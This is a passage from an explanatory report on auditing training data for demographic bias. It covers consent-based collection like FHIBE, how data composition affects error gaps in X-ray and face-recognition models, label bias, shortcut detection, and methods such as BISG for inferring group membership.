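They also tested two older image-and-text models, CLIP (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023). CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". BLIP-2 sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief" when asked for a person's job, and these answers varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry. Newer models may behave differently.

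Consent on these terms was expensive. Sony gathered 28,703 images and published 10,318 of them, rejecting 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. The images cost about $308,500, or $30 for each one published. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000, and neither figure includes the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved. At $30 each, ImageNet's 14 million images would have cost $420 million. Images for GeoDE, a dataset without human subjects, cost $1.08 each.

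FHIBE is therefore far too small to show how developers could train a large model on data gathered this way. It is also limited as a test set. Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, far fewer than an auditor needs to measure a modest gap in error rates. FHIBE's oldest participants are 75, so it includes nobody from the age group for which the triage model performs worst.

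Models also did better on FHIBE than on web-scraped tests for many tasks, probably in part because FHIBE's subjects tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. A benchmark made with consent can therefore overstate how well a model will work on ordinary pictures.

### Whether asking for consent skews the data

Asking for permission adds another source of nonresponse error. Suppose the hospitals wrote to everyone in a perfectly representative sample of the region, and 70% of people aged 80 or under agreed but only 40% of over-80s did. The over-80s' share of the scans would fall from 10% to

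(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 6%.

Weighting could restore the 10%, but old people who answer letters are probably fitter than those who don't.

FHIBE is an example of this. Participants had to pass a short English test, because all the project's documents were in English. Sony also excluded adults who might be unable to protect themselves because of illness, disability or cognitive impairment. Both rules guard against uninformed consent, but similar rules at a hospital would exclude many of the patients most likely to need an X-ray. Residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part either. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but legal risk is a likely one, because one of the states was Illinois, where residents had sued over Diversity in Faces.

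Sony aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but it ended up with too many young people and too few older or lighter-skinned people. Suppliers found old people hard to recruit and offered them more money, which may have tempted some participants to send in pictures of other people. Sony removed 3,848 images that it suspected were of other people. These images were more likely to show older and lighter-skinned people, so removing them to protect consent made the dataset less balanced. Reviewers then examined 400 of the remaining people more closely, found 14 of them online, and removed them too.

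This evidence comes from one project and doesn't separate the effect of asking for consent from the effect of recruiting through online suppliers. Collecting without consent also skews data, sometimes much more. Africa supplied 44.7% of FHIBE's images but only an estimated 1.7% to 3.0% of those in three datasets collected without consent. Merler and colleagues acknowledged that Flickr's users are a skewed group.

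A hospital could reduce the skew with an opt-out, telling all patients about the project and leaving out only those who object. If 5% of over-80s and 2% of younger people objected, the over-80s' share of the scans would be 9.7%, very close to their share of the region. But the dataset would include frail patients who never saw the notice, and Prabhu and Birhane object to using people's images without their knowledge.

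## Does changing the training data change who is served badly?

Auditors who check a dataset's composition expect a model to work better for a badly served group once developers add more of that group's data. Those who check the model's results are less sure, because a model can work badly for a group for reasons that more data won't fix. Adding data has helped in some experiments and not in others, depending largely on what causes the model's errors for that group.

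### Noise, bias and variance

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a group's error into three parts. One part is noise, the error that no model can avoid if it sees only the same data. Suppose the triage model receives old people's scans that look alike in every way it can use, and 90% of these patients have pneumonia. The best possible answer for every scan is "pneumonia", which is wrong for the other 10%.

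Suppose the developers train ten models on ten different samples of the same size. Eight answer "pneumonia" and two answer "no pneumonia", so the average error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. The models' answers differ because each model was trained on different examples, and this is variance. If larger samples made all ten answer "pneumonia", the error would fall to 10%.

Bias, in this statistical sense, means that the typical model's answer differs from the best possible answer, often because that kind of model is too simple to fit the group. If eight of the ten models answered "no pneumonia", the average error would be 74%. More data of the same kind might then lead all ten to give that wrong answer, raising the error to 90%.

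The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More records from a group reduce its variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Noise falls only if the developers measure something new, such as a blood test or an earlier scan of the same patient. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal error rates for both unless it gets new information or predicts less well than it could.

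### What a learning curve reveals

A learning curve plots a group's error against the number of its training examples. Chen and colleagues fit it with

error = α / n^β + δ.

The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ is the error that remains because of noise and any bias that more data can't remove. Developers draw the curve by training the model repeatedly on smaller parts of the data they already have. In the invented figures below, the error for people aged 80 or under has levelled off at 5%.

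| Training scans from over-80s | Error for over-80s | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40.0% | 35.0 |
| 400 | 34.1% | 29.1 |
| 800 (all available) | 30.0% | 25.0 |
| 3,200 (projected) | 25.0% | 20.0 |
| 12,800 (projected) | 22.5% | 17.5 |
| Unlimited (projected) | 20.0% | 15.0 |

The first doubling removes 5.9 points and the second 4.1, about 0.7 times as much. If every further doubling removes 0.7 times as much as the one before, all further doublings together would remove 4.1 × 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 10 points. More scans could therefore close about 10 points of today's 25-point gap, leaving about 15.

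Real curves are noisier. With 80 test scans, each error rate for the over-80s has a margin of error of about 10 points, which would hide the differences in the table. Chen and colleagues smoothed their curves by averaging over 50 random splits of their data, and still warn that the floor is hard to estimate. The projection also assumes that new scans resemble the old ones, which they wouldn't if the health authority started collecting scans from care homes.

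Developers also can't tell from the floor alone how much of it is bias and how much is noise. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers define both by comparison with the best possible classifier, which they rarely have. Developers can still try a more flexible model on the same data. The noise is the same for both models, so if the floor drops, part of it was bias.

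On real data, Chen and colleagues found gaps of each kind. Their model used US census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, without changing the mix of men and women, cut this gap by 40%. They project that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points. But the model also wrongly labelled 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women, and they project that this gap would be about 8 points even with unlimited data.

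The gap between women and men was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, using more detailed job categories might help more than adding women to the training data.

Their second case suggests that the largest group doesn't always get the most accurate predictions. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. White patients were 70.8% of the total, but the predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were 3.4%.

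### Sex ratios in chest X-rays

Chen and colleagues used projections to judge what more data would do. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues instead changed the mix of men and women directly. They trained networks to detect 14 conditions in ChestX-ray14, using training sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They kept the total number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and scored men and women separately, using the ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

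Networks trained only on images of men did worse on women than networks trained only on images of women, and the reverse was also true. When one sex made up only 25% of the training images, its average score was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Raising its share from 50% to 100% did not significantly improve its score, so using a balanced set did not measurably worsen results for either sex. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and in the CheXpert dataset.

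Women supply 43.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14 as published, which is much closer to half than to the 25% share that did harm in the experiment. The experiment shows that badly skewed collections can do harm, but it doesn't show that ChestX-ray14 itself serves women badly.

The result seems to conflict with Alloula and colleagues' finding that balancing by gender made little difference, but Alloula and colleagues retrained networks that had already been trained on X-rays of both sexes. Larrazabal and colleagues started from networks trained on everyday photographs, so in the extreme cases the training included no chest X-rays of one sex. Presumably a network needs far more examples of each sex to learn useful features than to adjust how it uses them.

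### Balanced and skewed face datasets

The effect of leaving a group out of the training data is clearest in face recognition. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) used BUPT-BalancedFace, a training set with about 300,000 images from each of four groups that its makers call African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained one model on all four groups and four more models with one group missing from each, then tested whether each model could tell if two photographs showed the same person.

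| Group tested | Accuracy after training on all four groups | Accuracy after training without this group |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| Caucasian | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% |

Leaving a group out of the training data lowered accuracy for that group by 4 to 13 points, and for each of the other three by less than one. Even with equal numbers from each group in training, accuracy was almost 3 points higher for Caucasian faces than for African ones. An auditor who looked only at the spread between groups would have preferred the model trained without Caucasian faces, which had the smallest spread but was less accurate for all four groups than the model trained on everything.

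Earlier researchers had also found that equal numbers in the training data don't guarantee equal results. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer varied the balance of men and women in 2020 and, according to Huber and colleagues, concluded that a balanced set does not necessarily reduce bias. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gwilliam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about race in 2021.

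Bultygov and colleagues add that models trained on large, skewed collections can be no more biased than models trained on BUPT-BalancedFace. They report that the standard deviation of accuracy across the same four groups ranged from 0.34 to 0.67 points for four models trained on skewed data, and from 0.49 to 0.94 for nine trained on the balanced set.

This measure favours the skewed models because they are more accurate overall (98% to 99%, against 95% to 97%), which leaves less room for percentage-point differences between groups. Comparing error rates as ratios reverses the result. The worst-served group had 1.4 to 1.9 times the error rate of the best-served group with balanced training, and 2.3 to 4.2 times with skewed training.

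The accuracy figures also use a separate threshold for each group, which can hide differences in false matches, as Grother and colleagues argued. Bultygov and colleagues also object to this, and they test some models with a shared threshold, set so that 1 in 1,000 comparisons between different Caucasian people gives a false match. The table compares two models with the same network design and training method.

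| Training data | African: false matches per 1,000 | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT-BalancedFace | 6.15 | 1.66 | 4.01 |
| Glint360K (larger, skewed) | 8.82 | 7.69 | 5.96 |

On this test, the model trained on the balanced set performed more evenly across groups, especially for Asian faces. But it still produced six times as many false matches for African faces as for Caucasian ones.

Dataset size confounds all these comparisons. BUPT-BalancedFace has about 1.2 million images, whereas two of the skewed sets, WebFace4M and WebFace12M, have about 4 million and 12 million. A group that made up only 5% of WebFace12M would have 600,000 images, twice as many as each group has in the balanced set. The skewed set may therefore do well because it contains more images of every group.

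Bultygov and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of one network trained separately on each of the two WebFace sets, which come from the same larger collection and presumably have a similar mix. With three times the data, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.34 points. With a shared threshold, African faces had 6.7 times as many false matches as Caucasian ones, down from 8.0 times. More data in similar proportions narrowed the gap somewhat, but a large gap remained.

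In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained the same network in the same way on BUPT-BalancedFace and on BUPT-GlobalFace, a larger set whose demographic mix is close to that of the world's population. They measured inequality between groups with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors.

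| Inequality between groups | Balanced training | Larger, skewed training |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, RFW test | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Missed matches, RFW test | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| False matches, BFW test | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Missed matches, BFW test | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With the larger, skewed set, missed matches were more equal on both tests. False matches were far less equal on BFW and no more or less equal on RFW. The RFW result is weak evidence, because the spacing of the published values suggests that each RFW figure is based on only about 11 false matches in total, compared with about 60 for BFW. The most likely explanation is that balance helps to equalise false matches and quantity helps to equalise missed ones, but this experiment also changed size and mix together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train on balanced and skewed sets of the same size.

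Developers can also reduce the gap without changing the training data. Bultygov and colleagues do this by adjusting the similarity score after training. Where a model places many different people's faces close together, two photographs must be more alike to count as a match. With the Glint360K model, this cut false matches per 1,000 from 8.82 to 0.91 for African faces and from 7.69 to 0.43 for Asian faces, with little change in accuracy. The method measures how crowded the faces are using a reference set of 54,000 people, so the composition of that set still mattered. The method worked far better when the set had equal numbers by race and sex.

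### A representative dataset with the wrong label

All these experiments treat the labels as correct. If a label measures the wrong thing, as when arrests are used to measure crime, even a well-sampled dataset can produce unfair decisions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by predicted health costs, which stood in for health needs.

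The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the top 3% of risk scores rose from 14.1% to 26.7%.

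Adding Black patients to the cost data would only have made the software better at predicting their lower costs. Dividing the error into noise, bias and variance would not have exposed the problem, because all three are measured against the recorded label. Chen and colleagues state that they do not address historical bias in labels.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) present a test called AEquity in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* to help developers choose between collecting more data and changing the label. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct each group's records, and use its learning curve to estimate how many examples it needs to learn that group. The estimates are on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so a difference of 1 means twice as many examples. If the estimates differ widely between groups with the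 same label, the label may pick out different kinds of patients in each group.

In 1,024 patients' records from the health-cost problem, AEquity measured a difference of 0.47 between Black and White patients classed as high-risk by total cost, equivalent to about 39% more examples. It showed no significant difference among those classed as high-risk by chronic conditions. These results agree with Obermeyer and colleagues' choice of label, but a model can learn two groups equally easily under a bad label, so someone who understands the medicine still has to decide what the label should measure.

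AEquity's advice on collecting data had mixed results with chest X-rays. With a medium-sized network, following it raised the score for detecting atelectasis (partial lung collapse) from 0.64 to 0.69 in Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 in White patients. For consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), the gap narrowed because the score fell slightly more for White patients than for Black patients. With a larger network, most gaps barely changed. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), the gap narrowed from 7.4 to 7.0 points, and the score fell slightly for both groups.

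### Shortcuts through the hospital or the camera

Even when the labels are sound, a model can rely on non-medical cues, such as the stamped text and scanner traces in the public X-ray collections. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that associated doctors' pen marks with malignancy and gave 40% more false positives on marked skin. The article also gives the example of a cancer clinic whose images often include a ruler and come from a different camera than a general clinic's. A model trained on both sets of images can learn to rely on the ruler, which won't be there when someone uses the model with a phone.

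Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT, a tool to find such shortcuts before developers train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool scores each recorded attribute, such as age, hospital or image size, on two questions.

Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between them, meaning the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose each of the two city hospitals supplies half the triage model's scans, and 10% of one hospital's scans are urgent but 30% of the other's. Overall, 20% are urgent, which gives an uncertainty of 0.722 bits. Knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.675, so the utility is about 0.047 bits. (G-AUDIT also rescales the figure and corrects it for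 chance.)

Detectability measures whether a model could predict the attribute from the scan. G-AUDIT trains a separate network to predict the attribute and tests it on scans that weren't in its training data. That network might identify a hospital by detecting a disease that is common there, so G-AUDIT trains one network on the urgent scans and another on the rest. It skips this split when the recorded data determine the label, because splitting by label could then create false associations.

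An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues audited a public collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
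| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the image, not the patient. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original height from other traces, probably of the camera or clinic. To estimate the possible damage, they inserted an artificial mark about as informative as these attributes, trained a model, and reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images. The ranking score fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a new clinic would rarely reverse the pattern completely.

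Drenkow and colleagues also examined passages from medical records that annotators had checked for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat those groups differently.

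G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes, and an expert has to decide whether a high score reveals a flaw or a genuine medical sign. It also doesn't check whether the data includes enough people from each group. Skin colour's score of zero means it didn't help to predict malignancy in this collection, which could also be true of a collection with hardly any dark-skinned patients. Auditors therefore still need to count the people in each group and test the finished model on them.

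If the triage model turned out to be using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting urgency, adding more scans of over-80s from the same two hospitals would not remove the shortcut. The developers would have to change the data's composition in another way, for example by making the proportion of urgent scans the same in each hospital's data.

### When composition matters

The composition of the training data matters most when a group is almost absent and its data differ from everyone else's in ways the model has not learned elsewhere. Under those conditions, Larrazabal and colleagues' networks did worse on the missing sex, and Huber and colleagues' did much worse on the missing group. Once a group is reasonably well represented, the number of its records probably matters more than its share. No experiment has established how much representation is enough in general. For men and women in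 X-rays, 25% was too little and 50% was enough, but a group as distinctive as bedside patients might need more.

The health authority could plot a learning curve for its over-80s before it pays for more scans. If the error is still falling at 800 scans, more should help. If it has levelled off, the money would be better spent on checking the labels, trying another kind of model or giving the model more information about each patient. Whichever it chooses, it should compare each group's error before and after the change, as well as the gap between groups.

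## Can an auditor tell which groups are in the data?

The health authority can count its over-80s because hospitals record dates of birth. Most datasets have no such field for ethnicity or disability, and a collection of web photographs may not even give people's ages. An auditor who wants to count groups, or compare error rates between them, can get the missing labels by asking people to describe themselves, having annotators judge them from a picture, or using software to guess from a proxy attribute.

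### Asking people

Researchers usually treat self-description as the standard for checking the other two methods. ADR UK's *Who gets to define ethnicity?* argues that people know their own identity better, and have more authority over it, than anyone assigning it from outside.

Even so, records of ethnicity don't always agree. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2021) linked English administrative records to the 2011 census. Ethnicity matched the census in 90.7% of hospital records, 92.4% of school records and 93.3% of talking-therapy records. Some mismatches may arise because a member of staff or a relative filled in the form for the person.

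Missing answers are a bigger problem. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, explain that members who answer differ from those who don't, so results for them don't generalise to the rest. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, but according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, the corrected figures gave the right direction for the bias but not a reliable estimate of its size.

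### Judging by eye

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of 200 million people in a collection of web images. To check the labels, two people annotated 648 of the images. Their agreement with each other on race was 0.654, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their average agreement with the software was 0.638, so replacing the software with another person would hardly have improved agreement. In the full collection, the software labeled the race of more than half of the people "unclear".

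Annotators agree more about gender. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), three annotators gave the same answer for 92.5% of the people pictured. On race, the two annotators in *SynPAIN* (2025) named the intended category for 93.0% and 90.5% of faces, but a computer had generated those faces to fit the categories, which made them easier to label. Agreement measures only how consistent the labels are, and none of these studies could compare the labels with what the people pictured would have said about themselves.

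The same category name can also mean different things in different datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained one classifier on each of four face datasets that all used the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. The classifier trained on the BFW dataset matched 90.3% of BFW's own labels but only 64.1% of those in another dataset, FairFace. The four classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Korean and Icelandic faces (agreement scores of 0.96 and 0.94), but much less about Filipino faces (0.47) and Baloch faces from western South Asia (0.35). Each ethnic sample had fewer than 50 faces, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

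### Guessing from names and addresses

In the United States, the usual software method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on who has a surname with figures on who lives in an area:

chance of belonging to a group ∝ (group's share of people with the surname) × (share of the group living in the area).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that one in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 40,000 White Americans live in a certain neighbourhood. BISG multiplies each group's share of the surname by the fraction of that group living in the neighbourhood. The two products are in the ratio 4 to 1, so BISG gives a resident with that surname an 80% chance of being Black.

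Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, compared such guesses with the race voters in two states had reported. Their version of the method also used voters' political party.

| Group | Members missed, Florida | Members missed, North Carolina | Others wrongly included, Florida | Others wrongly included, North Carolina |
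|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.7% | 6.9% | 24.7% | 31.6% |
| Black | 33.5% | 34.1% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 23.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 47.5% | 34.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Other | 99.7% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The method tends to label Black people in mostly White areas as White, because many Black and White Americans share surnames, which leaves the method relying heavily on the neighbourhood. In the richest areas it misclassified nearly all Black voters.

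Surname changes at marriage also cause errors. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested, on voters in six states, a version that also uses first names. It correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the gap came from women who had taken the surname of a husband of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, the method was right for 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one.

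The 2020 census lists leave out rare names, those that fewer than 100 people have. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that this disproportionately excludes names common in immigrant communities.

Auditors can make the errors worse by giving each person their most likely label. If 100 people each have a 30% chance of being Black and a 70% chance of being White, this rule gives a count of zero Black people, while adding up the probabilities gives 30. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) examines a commercial voter file that used the rule. In North Carolina, the file's share of Black voters was 28.2% below the self-reported share. About two-fifths of the shortfall came from the rule and the rest from the probabilities themselves. The researchers advise keeping the probabilities wherever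 possible.

### Correcting the count

Suppose 10% of the people in a dataset belong to a group, and a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The audit then reports

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 13.5%.

Epidemiologists have a correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which they use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by solving the equation above for the true share:

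true share = (reported share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate).

Here that is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is correct.

The correction needs error rates that hold for the dataset being audited. Suppose the next dataset has darker photographs, so that the classifier detects only 70% of members and wrongly flags 2% of others. If the true share is still 10%, the uncorrected estimate is 8.8%. Correcting it with the old rates gives (0.088 − 0.05)/0.85, or 4.5%, which is further from the true share.

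This could happen in practice. Based on Argyle and Barber's error rates, BISG would label about 3.7% of North Carolina's voters Hispanic, when the true share is 2.9%. An auditor who corrected the 3.7% with Florida's error rates would get about 0%, instead of the 2.9% that North Carolina's own rates would give.

If the correction gives an impossible answer, such as a negative share, the auditor knows the assumed rates are wrong. But wrong rates can also give a plausible answer, such as 4.5%, and the auditor can't detect the error from that answer alone.

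Small validation samples also make the result very uncertain. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. But the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 percentage points, larger than that figure.

Correcting a group's share does not correct comparisons between groups. Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of the group's members and 5% of everyone else, a gap of 15 points. In the first example, a third of the people the classifier flags are not members, so the error rate is 15% among flagged people and 5.2% among unflagged people. The measured gap shrinks to 9.8 points. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that guessed race shrinks disparities in this way even when most guesses are right.

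But the calculation assumes that the group members the classifier misses are like those it finds. Dong and colleagues cite two studies in which guessed labels exaggerated disparities. That could happen if, for example, the classifier missed mainly well-off Black people and the outcome depended on income.

### Measuring skin colour

An auditor of photographs can record skin colour instead of race, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists designed that scale to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. They first described only white skin and added the darkest types later, so it distinguishes poorly between dark skin tones. Non-experts also find its middle types hard to tell apart. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) merged types III and IV because its three annotators so rarely agreed on them.

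The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. But annotators still match the tones by eye, and *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* notes that lighting and the annotator's perception of colour can affect the result.

Software can measure colour directly. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L − 50)/b),

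where L is lightness from 0 to 100 and b is yellowness. With L = 70 and b = 15, the angle is 53°, which counts as light skin. If a darker exposure of the same face lowers L to 60, the angle drops to 34°, which counts as intermediate. The measure removes the annotator's judgement but not the effect of lighting, and it ignores redness.

No skin-colour scale identifies ethnicity, since a Tamil and a Nigerian can have the same skin tone. Chest X-rays don't show skin colour.

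### Continuous labels and "balanced" datasets

Another alternative to fixed categories is to score how strongly each face fits a category. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) scored the faces in BUPT-BalancedFace, which has equal numbers of people labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained a classifier on those labels and averaged its confidence over each person's photographs. The average score differed between the four groups, so the dataset was not balanced by this measure.

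The researchers then removed half the people labelled African and retrained a face-recognition model. Its accuracy on African faces was 92.8% when they kept the highest-scoring half and 90.0% when they kept the lowest-scoring half. The choice made almost no difference for Asian and Caucasian faces.

To balance the scores, they repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average.

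| Training set | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28,000 | 94.8% | 1.39 points |
| Random removal | 24,500 | 94.4% | 1.39 |
| Removal by score | 24,500 | 94.7% | 1.13 |
| Random removal | 14,000 | 91.8% | 1.62 |
| Removal by score | 14,000 | 91.8% | 0.55 |

Equal numbers of people therefore don't guarantee equally useful data. But Neto and colleagues' claim that balancing by score is consistently better seems too strong. In the smallest sets, removal by score gave accuracy only one point higher than random removal on African faces, and almost two points lower on Caucasian faces. One of their other balancing methods widened the spread between groups when it removed a quarter of the people.

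The score measures how easily a classifier recognises the dataset's own category, not how African or Asian someone is. A low score may mean a wrong label, mixed ancestry or an ethnic group that the dataset barely covers. Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed much less about Ethiopian faces than Gambian ones, so removing low scorers could remove many Ethiopians. The test set came from the same team as BUPT-BalancedFace and used the same four groups, so it might not reveal the harm from removing them.

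### People who don't fit the categories

Categories that work in one country may not work in another. BISG groups all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together, whereas the 1900 US census counted Chinese and Japanese people separately and Lebanon's voter file records religious sect. *ℓBISG* (2026) uses that census and the voter file to test a method that needs only lists of names typical of each group, so the method can work where no census links names to groups. Errors also vary with local customs. Dasanaike found that Lebanese women keep their family name when they marry but register to vote in their husband's locality, so their address can lead to errors.

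Web text raises a similar difficulty, because an auditor has to infer the groups from clues such as pronouns, dialect and words for social groups. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues advise adapting measures based on these clues to each place, since the words and their meanings vary.

Counts often miss people with several identities. ONS chose one ethnicity per person, although 9.9% of people with a stated ethnicity had more than one recorded. If someone's latest response was a refusal, ONS ignored any earlier answer, which affected 2.7 million people.

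Disabled people are even harder to count. An auditor can infer almost nothing about disability from a surname and address, and a photograph may show a wheelchair but not epilepsy. Hospital records list diagnoses, but people with the same diagnosis may differ in what they can do and in whether they call themselves disabled. The health authority could use bedside scans as a proxy for frailty, but this would miss a blind patient who can stand for a scan.

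### Privacy and measurement

Collecting these labels can cause harm. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, or reuse the data to discriminate. These harms most affect the people the audit is meant to protect, and they grow as an organisation collects more data and keeps it longer. But without any measurement, biases against those people would go undetected. The EU's Article 4a, on using sensitive data to detect bias, addresses the same conflict.

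Both arguments are sound, but measuring bias doesn't require a permanent list of everyone's race. At LinkedIn, one team holds the survey answers and BISG probabilities, and another holds the AI system's scores and outcomes. They match members through encrypted identifiers. The first team adds up the encrypted results for each group without being able to read them, and the second decrypts only the totals. Members can opt out. This protects privacy, although both teams work for the same company, and it doesn't correct BISG's errors.

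LinkedIn also randomly changes some survey answers before using them. With six categories, a system might keep each true answer half the time and change it to each of the other five a tenth of the time, so nobody can be sure of a person's true answer from the recorded one. A group with a true share of 10% appears as 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 14%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers (0.14 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 10%. The correction works well here because the designers set the error rates themselves.

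A separate custodian can hold the group labels so that the developer doesn't have them. Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe how Airbnb used an outside partner to estimate guests' perceived race when it measured gaps in booking acceptance. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that access to data held by third parties is still difficult in practice, and instead works out which results are possible given separate datasets. Totals alone reveal little about a group's error rate. If a model misreads 4% of all scans and 10% of patients belong to the group, that rate could be anything from 0% to 40%. Information that appears in both datasets, such as postcode, can narrow the range.

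The health authority could also ask a random sample of patients to describe themselves. If 1,000 answered, it could estimate, without a classifier, the share of a group that makes up 10% of patients to within about 1.9 percentage points. But the sample would include only about 100 members of that group, and about 10 from a group making up 1%, far too few to measure most gaps in error rates.

A classifier can help choose whom to ask. With the error rates in the first example, two-thirds of the people it flags are members, so asking 150 of them would find about 100. The authority would also have to ask some unflagged patients, because the members a classifier misses may differ from those it finds. It would then weight the answers to account for each patient's chance of selection. Hospital staff could ask at the patient's next visit, which would probably get more replies than a letter. They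 could delete the individual answers once the auditor had the totals.

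## Can outsiders learn where web-scale training data came from?

Companies train large language models to predict each next token, a word or part of a word, in text from billions of web pages. Nobody can ask the people who wrote these pages who they are, as a hospital can ask its patients. The writers are not a sample of any population, and no census of writing exists to compare them with. Auditors therefore use rough references, such as the number of people who speak each language.

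Some developers publish their training text, so anyone can examine it. The companies behind the leading commercial models keep most of theirs private, so outsiders can only test the finished models or read what the companies disclose.

### From crawl to corpus

Most public collections of web text start from Common Crawl, an archive of pages that a program called a crawler gathers from the web. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites research showing that crawlers can over-represent older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of speakers with its share of Common Crawl and of the datasets that developers post on Hugging Face.

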